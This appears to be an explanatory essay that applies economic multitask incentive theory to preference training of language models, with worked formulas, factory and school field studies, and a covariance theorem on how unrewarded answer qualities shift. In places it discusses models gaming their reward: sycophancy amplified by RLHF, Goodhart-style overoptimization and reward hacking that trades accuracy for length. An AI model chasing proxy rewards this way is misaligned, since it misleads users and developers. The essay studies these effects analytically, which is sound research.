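# Multitask incentive theory and RLHF: does rewarding what is easy to measure crowd out the rest?

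## Preference training and the multitask incentive problem in outline

In economics, the multitask incentive problem is the difficulty of paying someone for a job with several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. The standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) took this example from a debate at the time. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents expected teachers to drop whatever a standardized exam misses, such as encouraging curiosity or improving how pupils speak and write, and to spend the time on the narrow basic skills that the exam covers. The opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better.

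Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which opponents of incentive pay can be right. The burden of work depends on the total attention a worker gives to all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. The best contract can therefore be a flat wage, even when good measures of some of the work exist. In factories, piece rates raise the volume of output but lower its quality or, where inspection protects quality, lead to worse treatment of the machines that workers share. "Quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder," Holmstrom said in a lecture that MIT Sloan reported.

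A language model trained on people's preferences seems to be in a similar position. A rater reads two answers and picks one, a formula turns many such choices into a score, and training pushes the model towards answers with high scores. The rater can see at a glance that an answer is long and well laid out, but checking whether it is true may take an hour. If the score rewards easily seen qualities more reliably, multitask theory suggests that the model could lose some of the others. But a language model earns no wage and has no working day to divide, so applying the theory requires showing that something in training plays the role of the teacher's limited attention.

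### From a rater's choice to a trained model

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) takes its standard recipe from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text from the web. They train it further on a set of questions with good answers (roughly ten thousand in the early recipe), so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. Preference training starts from the resulting model, called the reference model.

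Next, the reference model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. OpenAI gathered such comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. In its basic form, the record of a comparison contains only which answer won, so the data are the same whether the rater chose that answer because it was correct or because it looked thorough.

The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for any answer to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

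P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so raters should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, and the less probable choice moves the scores more.

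The fitted reward combines everything that swayed the raters into one number, so it implicitly sets how much of one attribute makes up for a lack of another. Suppose raters choosing between two otherwise equal answers pick the one that is 100 words longer 60 percent of the time. To reproduce that preference, the reward must rise by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, when an answer grows by 100 words and nothing else changes. If every additional 100 words had the same effect, about 250 extra words would raise the reward as much as whatever separates A from B, which might be a factual error.

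In the last step the developers train the language model to earn reward, with a restraint. For each prompt, training seeks the distribution of answers that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two are identical and large when the trained model often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write. The number β is the optimization strength. A large β makes the penalty light and lets training push hard towards high reward; a small one holds the model near its starting point. (Lambert attaches β to the penalty itself, which is the inverse of this usage.)

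This problem has an exact solution, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses as its starting point. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(β × r). Suppose the reference model writes only the same two answers, each half the time. At β = 1, the trained model writes A 73 percent of the time, exactly as often as raters would pick it. At β = 3, it writes A 95 percent of the time. So the model can give one answer almost every time even when raters prefer it only modestly. Working algorithms only approximate this solution, but it shows that this kind of training reweights answers the reference model could already produce.

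Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without training the language model further. The reference model generates N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Raising N has much the same effect as raising β, because the selected answer comes from higher in the range of rewards.

### What newer practices keep and what they change

Preference training is now one stage among several, and Lambert's September 2026 edition describes recipes with many rounds and several kinds of reward. The KL penalty against a reference model is still the most popular restraint. Whether the multitask question still applies to these recipes depends on what sets the reward.

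Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, keeps the same incentives. It drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The objective is still reward minus a KL penalty, but the reward is now implied by how far the model's probabilities have shifted from the reference model's. The model therefore still learns any preference for longer answers that is present in the pairs.

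Another variant replaces the human rater with a language model and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, the model chooses between two answers using a written principle. AI raters are attractive because they are cheaper. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI comparison at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. The bias is the greater worry for the multitask question, because random disagreement among raters tends to average out over many comparisons, while a consistent preference for one attribute does not.

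Rubrics change more, because someone sets the rewards in advance, whereas RLHF infers them from choices. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, often with a weight for each, and a language model grades answers against it. One template that Lambert reprints calls for 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for things a good answer contains and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. Qualities the list leaves out still get no reward, and those it mentions vaguely may get little. In another of Lambert's examples, the prompt requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Only one of the rubric's ten criteria mentions accuracy, in the same sentence as clarity and good organization, and it is listed as a "principle" rather than a "hard rule".

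The largest departure is the checkable reward, where a program, rather than a rater comparing answers, decides whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a checkable reward favours wrong answers, somebody has specified the check badly, whereas a bias in a preference reward reflects what the raters themselves favoured. Yet a checkable reward looks more like the teacher's exam than RLHF does, because it measures one thing well and, unless the developers add something, doesn't reward a clear explanation on the way to the right result. Some recipes do add something. For example, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined checkable rewards with reward models fitted to general preferences.

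### Three outcomes and one familiar law

People who complain that RLHF rewards the wrong things may mean any of three outcomes. Suppose a reference model answers 70 of 100 factual questions correctly, and training it with a reward for length makes its answers twice as long.

If the trained model now gets 64 right, and the drop is due to the reward for length, that is diversion. A quality that the reward ignores has fallen below the reference model's level because the reward favors something else. Opponents of test-based pay predicted the same decline in pupils' curiosity and writing. If the trained model still gets 70 right, that is non-improvement. The reward has gone up while accuracy has stayed at the reference model's level, as when pupils do better on the exam and write no worse than before.

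The reward overweights length if it gives length more weight than the people who commissioned the training would give it on reflection. The number of correct answers is not enough to determine whether this has happened, because the reward can overweight length while accuracy falls, or while accuracy rises to 75 and answers are twice as long as readers wanted.

Evidence often fits all three. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on human preferences between answers to open-ended questions, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. They acknowledge that longer answers might carry more information. The growth alone shows only that the training favoured longer answers. To find diversion, researchers have to measure some other quality before and after training. Preferably, they would also compare a second training run in which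 length is not rewarded, because accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the reward.

Shapira and colleagues give a more exact condition for the first two outcomes. When optimization is weak, the average level of any attribute changes by about β times the covariance between that attribute and the reward, taken over the reference model's own answers to the prompt. An attribute that tends to be higher in high-reward answers therefore increases, even if no rater considered it. It decreases if the covariance is negative and stays roughly the same if the covariance is zero. For example, a reward for length would lower accuracy if the reference model's longer answers to a question contain more errors than its shorter ones, and raise it if they contain fewer. Stronger optimization can reverse the direction of the change, because a few rare answers with extremely high rewards may dominate the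 average.

The more familiar explanation for failures of this sort is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Lambert applies it to RLHF. The reward model's score stands in for what users want, and as training optimizes for that score, real quality first improves and then declines while the score keeps rising. He lists stock phrases, needless hedging and pandering to the user among the signs of this in early chat models, and says it is an open question which errors in the training process cause them.

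Examples from schools show that the law and the multitask problem are not quite the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Scores obtained that way are poor evidence even of basic skills, so the measure has failed. An article in Education Next considers what happens if every school spends three weeks on test preparation. Differences in scores would still reflect differences in what pupils know, so the measure would still work, but all the pupils would have lost three weeks to exercises of little lasting use.

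Multitask theory was built to explain that second kind of loss, which a language model could suffer even when the reward model still ranks answers well. A developer can use the covariance condition to predict which way an attribute will move, but only after measuring how it varies with the reward. The condition does not explain why accuracy and length would trade off in one model and rise together in another. Economists' explanation for workers is that tasks crowd each other out when they compete for the same attention, but not when they make each other easier. This raises two questions about preference training. Does RLHF produce diversion, non-improvement or overpayment, and for which attributes? And does the economics help anyone predict the answer before the training run is over?

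## The economic model: how paying for one task changes effort on another

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, whether one task crowds out another depends on whether doing more of one raises or lowers the worker's private cost of doing more of the other.

The worker chooses an amount of effort for each task, t1 for the first, t2 for the second and so on. These efforts are worth B(t1, t2, …) to the employer. They cost the worker C(t1, t2, …), which covers tiredness, tedium and lost time, all expressed in money. The employer sees only a measured result for each task, equal to the effort plus a random error. The variance of the error, σ², is small for a task like packing boxes and large for one like building a firm's reputation. For a task that nobody can measure, σ² is infinite.

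Pay is a fixed sum plus a pay rate, α, for every unit of measured result. Real contracts are often more complicated, with bonuses for reaching a target, but Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that a constant rate is best if the worker can adjust effort as results come in. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, she has a reason to delay sales until the next month if she has already reached the target or is far short of it. If every sale earned the same amount, she would gain nothing by delaying.

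Random error in the measured result makes the worker's income vary, and a worker who dislikes risk values a variable income at less than its average. If only task 1 earns pay, the discount in this model is ½·r·α1²·σ1², where r is the strength of the worker's dislike of risk, not the reward r in preference training.

### How effort responds to pay

The errors average out to zero, so each extra unit of effort on task 1 raises expected pay by α1. The worker adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

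α1 = C1 and α2 = C2

C1 and C2 are the marginal costs of tasks 1 and 2, meaning the cost of one more unit of each. If the employer cannot measure task 2, α2 is zero, and the worker does task 2 only until doing a little more would start to be a burden.

Now suppose the employer raises α1 slightly. Both conditions must still hold, so the changes in effort, dt1 and dt2, must satisfy

C11·dt1 + C12·dt2 = dα1

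C12·dt1 + C22·dt2 = 0

C11 is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 1 rises as the worker does more of task 1, and C22 is the same for task 2. C12 connects the tasks: it is the amount by which an extra unit of task 1 raises the marginal cost of task 2. From the second line, dt2 equals −(C12/C22)·dt1. Putting that into the first line gives both responses:

dt1/dα1 = C22 / (C11·C22 − C12²)

dt2/dα1 = −C12 / (C11·C22 − C12²)

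For any number of tasks, the table of responses is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of C. With two tasks, the denominator is positive because the model assumes that C curves upwards in every direction. Higher pay for task 1 therefore always increases effort on task 1. Effort on task 2 falls if the tasks are substitutes (C12 above zero), rises if they are complements (C12 below zero), and does not change if C12 is zero.

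Suppose a worker on a flat wage puts one unit of effort into each of two tasks. Let x1 and x2 be effort above that unpaid level, and let the cost be ½x1² + ½x2² + c·x1·x2, so that C11 and C22 are both 1 and C12 is c. The employer then starts paying 0.6 per unit for task 1 and nothing for task 2. With c = 0.5, the two conditions are x1 + 0.5·x2 = 0.6 and 0.5·x1 + x2 = 0, which give x1 = 0.8 and x2 = −0.4. The same calculation for other values of c gives the following efforts.

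| Relation between the tasks | c | Effort on task 1 (paid) | Effort on task 2 (unpaid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, for comparison | any | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Independent | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Effort on task 1, the paid task, rises to 1.8 whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Effort on task 2 falls by 40 percent if they are substitutes and rises by 40 percent if they are complements, but an employer who looks only at task 1 would see the same success in both cases.

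Crowding out also requires that the worker already put some unpaid effort into task 2. If this worker put in none, then even with c = 0.5, effort on task 2 would stay at zero while effort on task 1 rose by 0.6. In the terms used earlier, this would be non-improvement instead of diversion. Models with a single task usually assume that nobody works without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that this assumption is harmless there because it doesn't change the best contract. With several tasks, it matters a great deal. They assume instead that people enjoy work up to a limit, so a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches some higher-order thinking.

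In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) stated the theory more loosely, without either condition, writing that paying for any subset of tasks will move activity away from the unpaid ones. That is true in only one of the three cases in the table.

### The best rate for the task that can be measured

The fixed sum can divide the gains between employer and worker in any proportion, so both want the pay rate that makes the total as large as possible. The total is B minus C minus the discount for risk. When the employer can measure only task 1, and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

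α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the net value to the employer of one more unit of task 1. B1 is the value of that unit itself, B2 is the value of a unit of task 2, and C12/C22 is the number of units of task 2 the worker gives up for each extra unit of task 1. When the tasks are substitutes, the employer subtracts the value of the lost work on task 2. When they are complements, C12 is negative, so the second term becomes a gain and the best rate is higher than it would be for task 1 alone.

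The denominator accounts for risk, and grows with the worker's risk aversion, r, and the variance of the error in measuring task 1, σ1². The last bracket is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 1 rises once the worker has adjusted task 2. This rate is the inverse of dt1/dα1, so when it is large, effort responds weakly to pay, and the employer would expose the worker to a lot of risk for little extra work.

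In the example, let a unit of either task be worth 1 to the employer and let r·σ1² equal 1. The best rate is then 0.29 if the tasks are substitutes (c = 0.5), 0.50 if they are independent, and 0.86 if they are complements (c = −0.5). Doubling the value of task 2 lowers the rate for substitutes to zero, because each extra unit of task 1 now loses the employer as much value in task 2 as it adds. If task 2 is worth still more, the rate becomes negative, meaning the employer does best by charging the worker for measured output. But a worker who can hide output for free would then do so, and Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best rate can therefore be zero for a useful task, even one that the employer measures without error.

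The formula does not include the second derivatives of B. Whether two tasks are substitutes or complements depends on how they burden the worker, not on whether the employer needs both done.

### Why a home contractor may get no bonus at all

Home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Commercial building contracts often have such clauses, so the difficulty cannot be in writing them. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to what the customer can check besides timing. A commercial buyer can specify and monitor quality standards, whereas a homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

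For this case they assume that the contractor's cost depends only on total hours, so the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. An extra hour on either one raises the marginal cost of both by the same amount. C11, C12 and C22 are then equal, so the denominator in the response formulas is zero, and effort jumps instead of shifting gradually.

Suppose the contractor is content to work 40 hours for a flat fee. He doesn't care how he divides them, so he is willing to spend them as the homeowner wishes, say 25 hours on careful work and 15 on keeping to the schedule. If the homeowner adds a small payment for punctuality, every hour he moves from careful work to the schedule earns him money and takes no extra effort, so he moves all 25. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any unmeasured care is worthless, even if it is on time. Penalizing punctuality fails too, because he would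 then ignore the schedule and work fewer than 40 hours, so the best contract is the flat fee.

This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. If the hours were not perfectly interchangeable, the best rate would usually be low instead of zero. The conclusion also requires that a contractor with no preference between tasks does what the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that the clauses could be missing for another reason, since customers often change the design halfway through and a deadline would then lose its force.

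An employer can still use some incentive pay if quality can be measured, even poorly. Holmström explains that the employer then has to pay the same rate for quality as for quantity, so that the worker has no reason to prefer either. A worse measure of quality exposes the worker to more risk at any given rate, so the common rate has to be lower. If there is no measure of quality, both rates go to zero.

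The proof doesn't depend on the contractor's dislike of risk, so the result holds even if he is risk-neutral. In models with one task, dislike of risk usually stops the employer from offering stronger incentives. If the worker is risk-neutral, the employer can let him keep everything the job produces in return for a fixed fee, and he will then make the effort that is best for both. The homeowner can't do this because she can't transfer her satisfaction with good advice to the contractor. Setting r to zero in the formula for the best rate makes the denominator 1 but leaves the loss on task 2 in the numerator.

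### Measures that reward the wrong thing

So far the employer's measure has been accurate about one task and uninformative about the other, but a measure can also give credit for work that has no value to the employer. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that contracts that base pay on something other than the employer's objective generally fail to produce the best effort, even from a risk-neutral worker. How far they fall short depends on how the measure relates to the objective. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the worker in Baker's model misallocates effort across circumstances, but the same mathematics describes effort across tasks.

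Holmström's lecture gives a simple version of the model. The employer values only task 1, but the performance measure is t1 + t2, the sum of the worker's effort on both tasks, where task 2 is a way of inflating the figures. Suppose effort costs the worker ½t1² + ½t2², and the worker does nothing without pay. At a pay rate of α, the worker puts α into each task, so half of the effort is worthless to the employer. The employer receives work worth α, and the worker's cost is α². The difference peaks at 0.25, when α is 0.5. If the employer could pay for task 1 alone, a rate of 1 would yield 0.5. The distorted measure therefore halves the possible gain, even though the model has no random error and the worker is not averse to risk.

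Effort on the valuable task, task 1, rose from zero to 0.5 in this example, so it was not crowded out. The two tasks are independent in the worker's cost function, so this kind of distortion wastes effort even when tasks are not substitutes. In the earlier terms, this is overpayment, because the measure gives weight to something the employer doesn't want at all.

Holmström's example from business is the bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the bank raised its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts counted towards bonuses but brought in only about $2.6 million, and the bank later paid $185 million in penalties.

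### Two field tests

Much of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite concerns the contracts firms choose. For example, makers of electronic components tend to employ their own salespeople where individual sales are hard to measure. This fits the theory but doesn't show how workers respond when their pay changes. Testing their response requires a pay change made for reasons unrelated to the workers, and a measure they don't know about of the quality they aren't paid for.

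*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) studied 126 workers who did simple jobs such as packaging in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories counted each worker's output, but checked at most 5 percent of it for quality and didn't record who had made the faulty pieces. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every piece and count each worker's defects per hour.

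Each session had three rounds, typically a day each. The first was a baseline. In the second, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped in the third round. The target averaged 24 percent more than baseline output, and the bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay.

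Hourly output was 16.2 percent higher with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, and the defect rate was 72.4 percent higher. The defect figure comes from a statistical model that compares each worker with herself on a logarithmic scale. The plain averages show a smaller increase, from 1.2 percent of possible defects with the letter to 1.6 percent with the bonus. The factories still produced more usable output with the bonus, despite the extra defects. The letter alone raised output by about 9 percent over the baseline, with no significant change in defects in the same statistical model. This suggests that quality fell because the bonus gave workers a financial reason to put speed first, not simply because they worked faster.

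The loss of quality was also limited to workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. For them, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percent and the defect rate by 97.0 percent. For workers already on piece rates, output rose by 3.7 percent and the defect rate did not change significantly. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), likewise reports a statistically significant loss of quality only for flat-wage workers. The researchers suggest that workers on piece rates were already close to the most they could produce. The model predicts a smaller response from these workers on both tasks, under some extra assumptions about how fast marginal costs rise. But the factories had set their own base pay and the two groups did different jobs, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized one.

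Secrecy seems to have mattered. Hong and colleagues say earlier tests had mixed results, and that workers in most of them knew the employer could see quality even if she didn't pay for it. In an earlier experiment at one of the five factories, workers received a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and quality did not suffer. An employer who can see quality can reward it later in other ways, so the pay rate in the contract may not be the workers' only incentive.

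The results were different in Kenya, where Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (*Teacher Incentives*, 2010) studied 100 primary schools. Fifty of the schools, chosen at random, entered a two-year contest. Teachers in the winning schools received prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. Results on the government's district exams determined the winners, and pupils who missed an exam were assigned very low scores. The researchers also had access to a separate exam that did not affect the prizes.

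In the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the contest schools. About two-thirds of that came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exams. The difference was close to zero on the separate exam, which was mostly fill-in-the-blank, while the government exams were multiple choice. Headmasters reported more test preparation sessions, but teachers were absent about as often as before, roughly one day in five, and set no more homework.

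By the definitions used here, this looks like non-improvement, and Glewwe and colleagues note that they saw none of the harm that might have occurred if the tasks were substitutes. One possible explanation is that preparation sessions took place outside normal school hours, so they may have taken time from teachers' evenings and holidays instead of from lessons. However, the estimates cannot rule out some harm, because the margin of error for the separate exam allows a fall of up to about 0.14 standard deviations. The prizes also depended on the whole school's average, which gave each teacher only a weak reason to change anything.

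Glewwe and colleagues compare their trial with a similar one in India, which found gains on unfamiliar questions meant to test understanding, and even in subjects for which teachers earned no reward. Teaching for the exam may have made other learning easier, as it would if the tasks were complements. Or pupils may have applied tricks for answering multiple-choice questions to the other tests.

The model is consistent with all of these results because C12, which describes how work on one task changes the cost of the other, can be positive, zero or negative. Neither the Chinese nor the Kenyan study measured C12 in advance. Hong and colleagues assumed that speed and care were substitutes and then found the loss they expected. In Kenya, the absence of a loss is the main evidence about how the tasks were related. Forecasting crowding out would require an estimate of C12 from before the pay changed.

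## What counts as effort, cost and pay when a language model is trained

Economists usually have to infer a worker's private cost of effort, such as tiredness and lost time, from the worker's behavior. In preference training, the KL penalty is a similar cost, but developers write it into the formula that training maximizes. If the penalty corresponds to the worker's cost of effort, developers could estimate C12 before training starts, using only a sample of the reference model's answers. C12 is the term that determines whether one task crowds out another.

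Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared an AI system's reward function to an employment contract and suggested modelling gaps in the reward function as a multitask problem. For example, a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Strong rewards for speed may then make the car's driving less cooperative. Turning this comparison into a calculation requires matching every part of the economic model to something in training.

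### The parts of the model and their counterparts

| Economic model | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Effort on each task (t1, t2, …) | Average level of each attribute in the trained model's answers |
| Pay | Reward |
| Pay rate for task 1 (α1) | Rise in reward when attribute 1 rises by one unit and the others stay fixed (a1) |
| Effort under a flat wage | Average level of each attribute in the reference model's answers |
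| Private cost of effort (C) | KL divergence from the reference model, times 1/β |
| Value to the employer (B) | Value of the answers, on reflection, to the people who commissioned the training |

A worker chooses effort directly, whereas accuracy and length are properties of a finished answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that one can always redefine the worker's choices as the results themselves, so this difference does not matter.

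Pay rates are harder to identify. If developers grade answers with a weighted rubric, the weights are the pay rates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes many RLHF rewards as weighted sums of criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and style. A reward model fitted to raters' choices has no such list of weights. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose obtaining its pay rates by automatic differentiation, a standard way of computing how a network's output responds to its input. But the input is text, and changing its length also changes other attributes, so researchers have to compare answers that differ mainly in one attribute or separate the attributes statistically. The pay rate may also vary, since a tenth extra paragraph probably raises the reward less than the first.

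The counterpart of unpaid effort is the quality a reference model shows before reward training. It matters most for diversion, because a quality can only fall if the reference model already has some of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A person with the same contract would walk around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention it, because people bring norms and habits to a job. A reference model is somewhere between the robot and the person. It has learned from human writing and good example answers, so it is often accurate and polite before anyone rewards it for either.

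### Why KL divergence and not tokens, capacity or training time

The length of the day limits a teacher's attention. Tokens limit a language model in a similar way when developers cap or penalize length, since a token used for a compliment can't also state a fact. Wang and Huang's model gives the AI system a fixed budget of effort, which they justify by the finite computation behind any output. But a budget forces a trade-off only if it runs out. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, answers more than doubled in length during training, so the model had room to add one thing without removing another. Some attributes also use very few tokens. For example, changing "this is" to "this may be" adds only one word.

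A language model writes one token at a time, and the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this identity in a proof. A change that affects the choice of many tokens therefore tends to add more KL divergence than an equally large change to a few.

Model capacity is another candidate for the scarce resource. A network has a fixed number of weights, and training it for a new task can damage its earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If capacity were the scarce resource, the amount of change in the weights should predict the damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the best predictor. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Some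 runs used reinforcement learning with a reward for success, and others trained the model to imitate example answers.

KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 71 percent of the variation in how much earlier skill the language models lost. In a small image classifier, it explained 96 percent. The size of the weight changes and two other measures of how the weights had changed were less consistent predictors. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a more direct test on the classifier. Many sets of labels counted as correct on its new task, so they worked out which set was closest in KL divergence to the original network. Training on those labels preserved the old skill better than reinforcement learning did.

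Other results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, although it had only six runs for each combination of model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between the two under GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but an explicit KL penalty kept the models close to where they began, which may have left too little variation to detect one. All of these experiments measure skills on other tasks, whereas the mapping concerns several attributes of the same answer, so they only indirectly support treating KL divergence as the scarce resource.

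Training time is also limited, but it seems to matter through its effect on KL divergence. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats small learning rates and early stopping as implicit limits on how far a model can drift. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs, yet those models stayed closer to the original than models trained to imitate examples. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of answers the model has just generated, which means that training mostly reweights what the model was already likely to write. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the retention of old skills to these self-generated answers rather than to the KL penalty. A training recipe without a KL penalty may therefore still limit drift in a similar way, but its settings give no value for β.

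KL divergence is the best candidate because it is part of what training maximizes and applies to every attribute. In practice, it works more like a penalty that training accepts whenever the extra reward outweighs it than a fixed allowance like the hours in a day. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the square root of twice the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 0.2. But above 0.5 the limit exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the change, and a 100-token answer reaches 0.5 with a divergence of only 0.005 per token.

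### The covariance theorem

Shapira and colleagues proved how much any attribute changes at a given β. Let g be the attribute's level in an answer to a particular prompt, and let r be the answer's reward. The exact result is

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / average of exp(β × r)

Both the covariance and the average on the right are over the reference model's answers to that prompt. The proof is short. Because the ideal trained model reweights the reference model's answers by exp(β × r), its average of g is the reference model's average of g × exp(β × r), divided by the average of exp(β × r). Subtracting the old average of g leaves a covariance in the numerator. When β is small, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the result reduces to the condition given earlier for weak optimization,

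change in average g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

with an error that shrinks like β².

For a yes-or-no attribute, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the average reward of answers that have the attribute minus the average reward of those that don't, where p is the share that have it. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, and its wrong answers are longer and so earn 1.4 on average, against 1.0 for its correct ones. The covariance between correctness and reward is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.084. At β = 0.5, the approximation gives a fall of 4.2 percentage points, to 65.8 percent. If every correct answer earned 1.0 and every wrong one 1.4, the exact figure would be 65.6 percent.

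If the reference model were right 99 percent of the time, the same gap in reward would lower accuracy by only 0.2 points, because the model would produce few wrong answers for training to reinforce. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues argue that weak training hardly increases agreement with users' mistakes if the reference model is already very likely to give the correct answer whatever the user believes.

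The covariance has to be computed across different answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts to get a figure for a whole dataset. Hard questions may get longer and less accurate answers than easy ones, which could make length and accuracy negatively correlated across the dataset even if the reference model's longer answers to any given question are more accurate.

The simple form also applies only near the starting point. As β rises, an attribute always changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current model, not the reference model. If training alters the mix of answers enough, that covariance can shrink or change sign. For best-of-N selection, the exact change is N · Cov(g, U^(N − 1)), where U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. In Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, the sign of the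 reward gap correctly predicted whether agreement with users' false beliefs rose or fell.

### A derivation for Gaussian attributes

The following derivation uses standard mathematics but does not come from any of the works cited here. Suppose that the attributes of the reference model's answers to a prompt, q, follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and covariance matrix S. The mean lists the attributes' average levels, and the covariance matrix shows how much each attribute varies and how the attributes vary together. Let the reward be the weighted sum a·q = a1·q1 + a2·q2 + …, where the weights are the pay rates.

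To move the average levels from m to t, training has to make some answers more likely and others less. The smallest KL divergence that achieves this is

½(t − m)ᵀS⁻¹(t − m)

Training reaches this minimum by shifting the whole distribution without changing its shape. It then chooses t to maximize

a·t − (1/β) × ½(t − m)ᵀS⁻¹(t − m)

The best t satisfies

a = (1/β)S⁻¹(t − m), or equivalently t − m = βSa

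The first equation is the worker's condition that each pay rate equals the marginal cost of its task. The table of second derivatives of the cost, which contains C11, C12 and C22, is S⁻¹/β. The second equation agrees with the covariance theorem, because Sa lists each attribute's covariance with the reward. For Gaussian attributes and a reward of this form, the simple version of the theorem is exact at every β.

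With two attributes that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ,

C12 = −ρ / (β(1 − ρ²))

C12 is positive when ρ is negative, so two attributes are substitutes if they are negatively correlated in the reference model's answers and complements if they are positively correlated.

Let ρ be −0.5, β be 4/3, and the pay rates be 0.6 for attribute 1 and zero for attribute 2. Then C11 and C22 are both 1 and C12 is 0.5. The worker with substitute tasks in the economic example had the same costs and also earned 0.6 per unit for task 1. Since β·a1 is 0.8, attribute 1 rises by 0.8 and attribute 2 falls by 0.4, the same changes as in the worker's efforts. Changes in the attributes are measured in standard deviations among the reference model's answers.

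Attribute 2 falls because most of the reference model's answers that are high in attribute 1 are low in attribute 2. Making those answers more likely raises the average for attribute 1 and lowers it for attribute 2, at a KL divergence of 0.32. Training could instead favour the rarer answers that are high in attribute 1 and no lower than usual in attribute 2. That would raise attribute 1 just as much, but it would require a KL divergence of 0.43 without increasing the reward.

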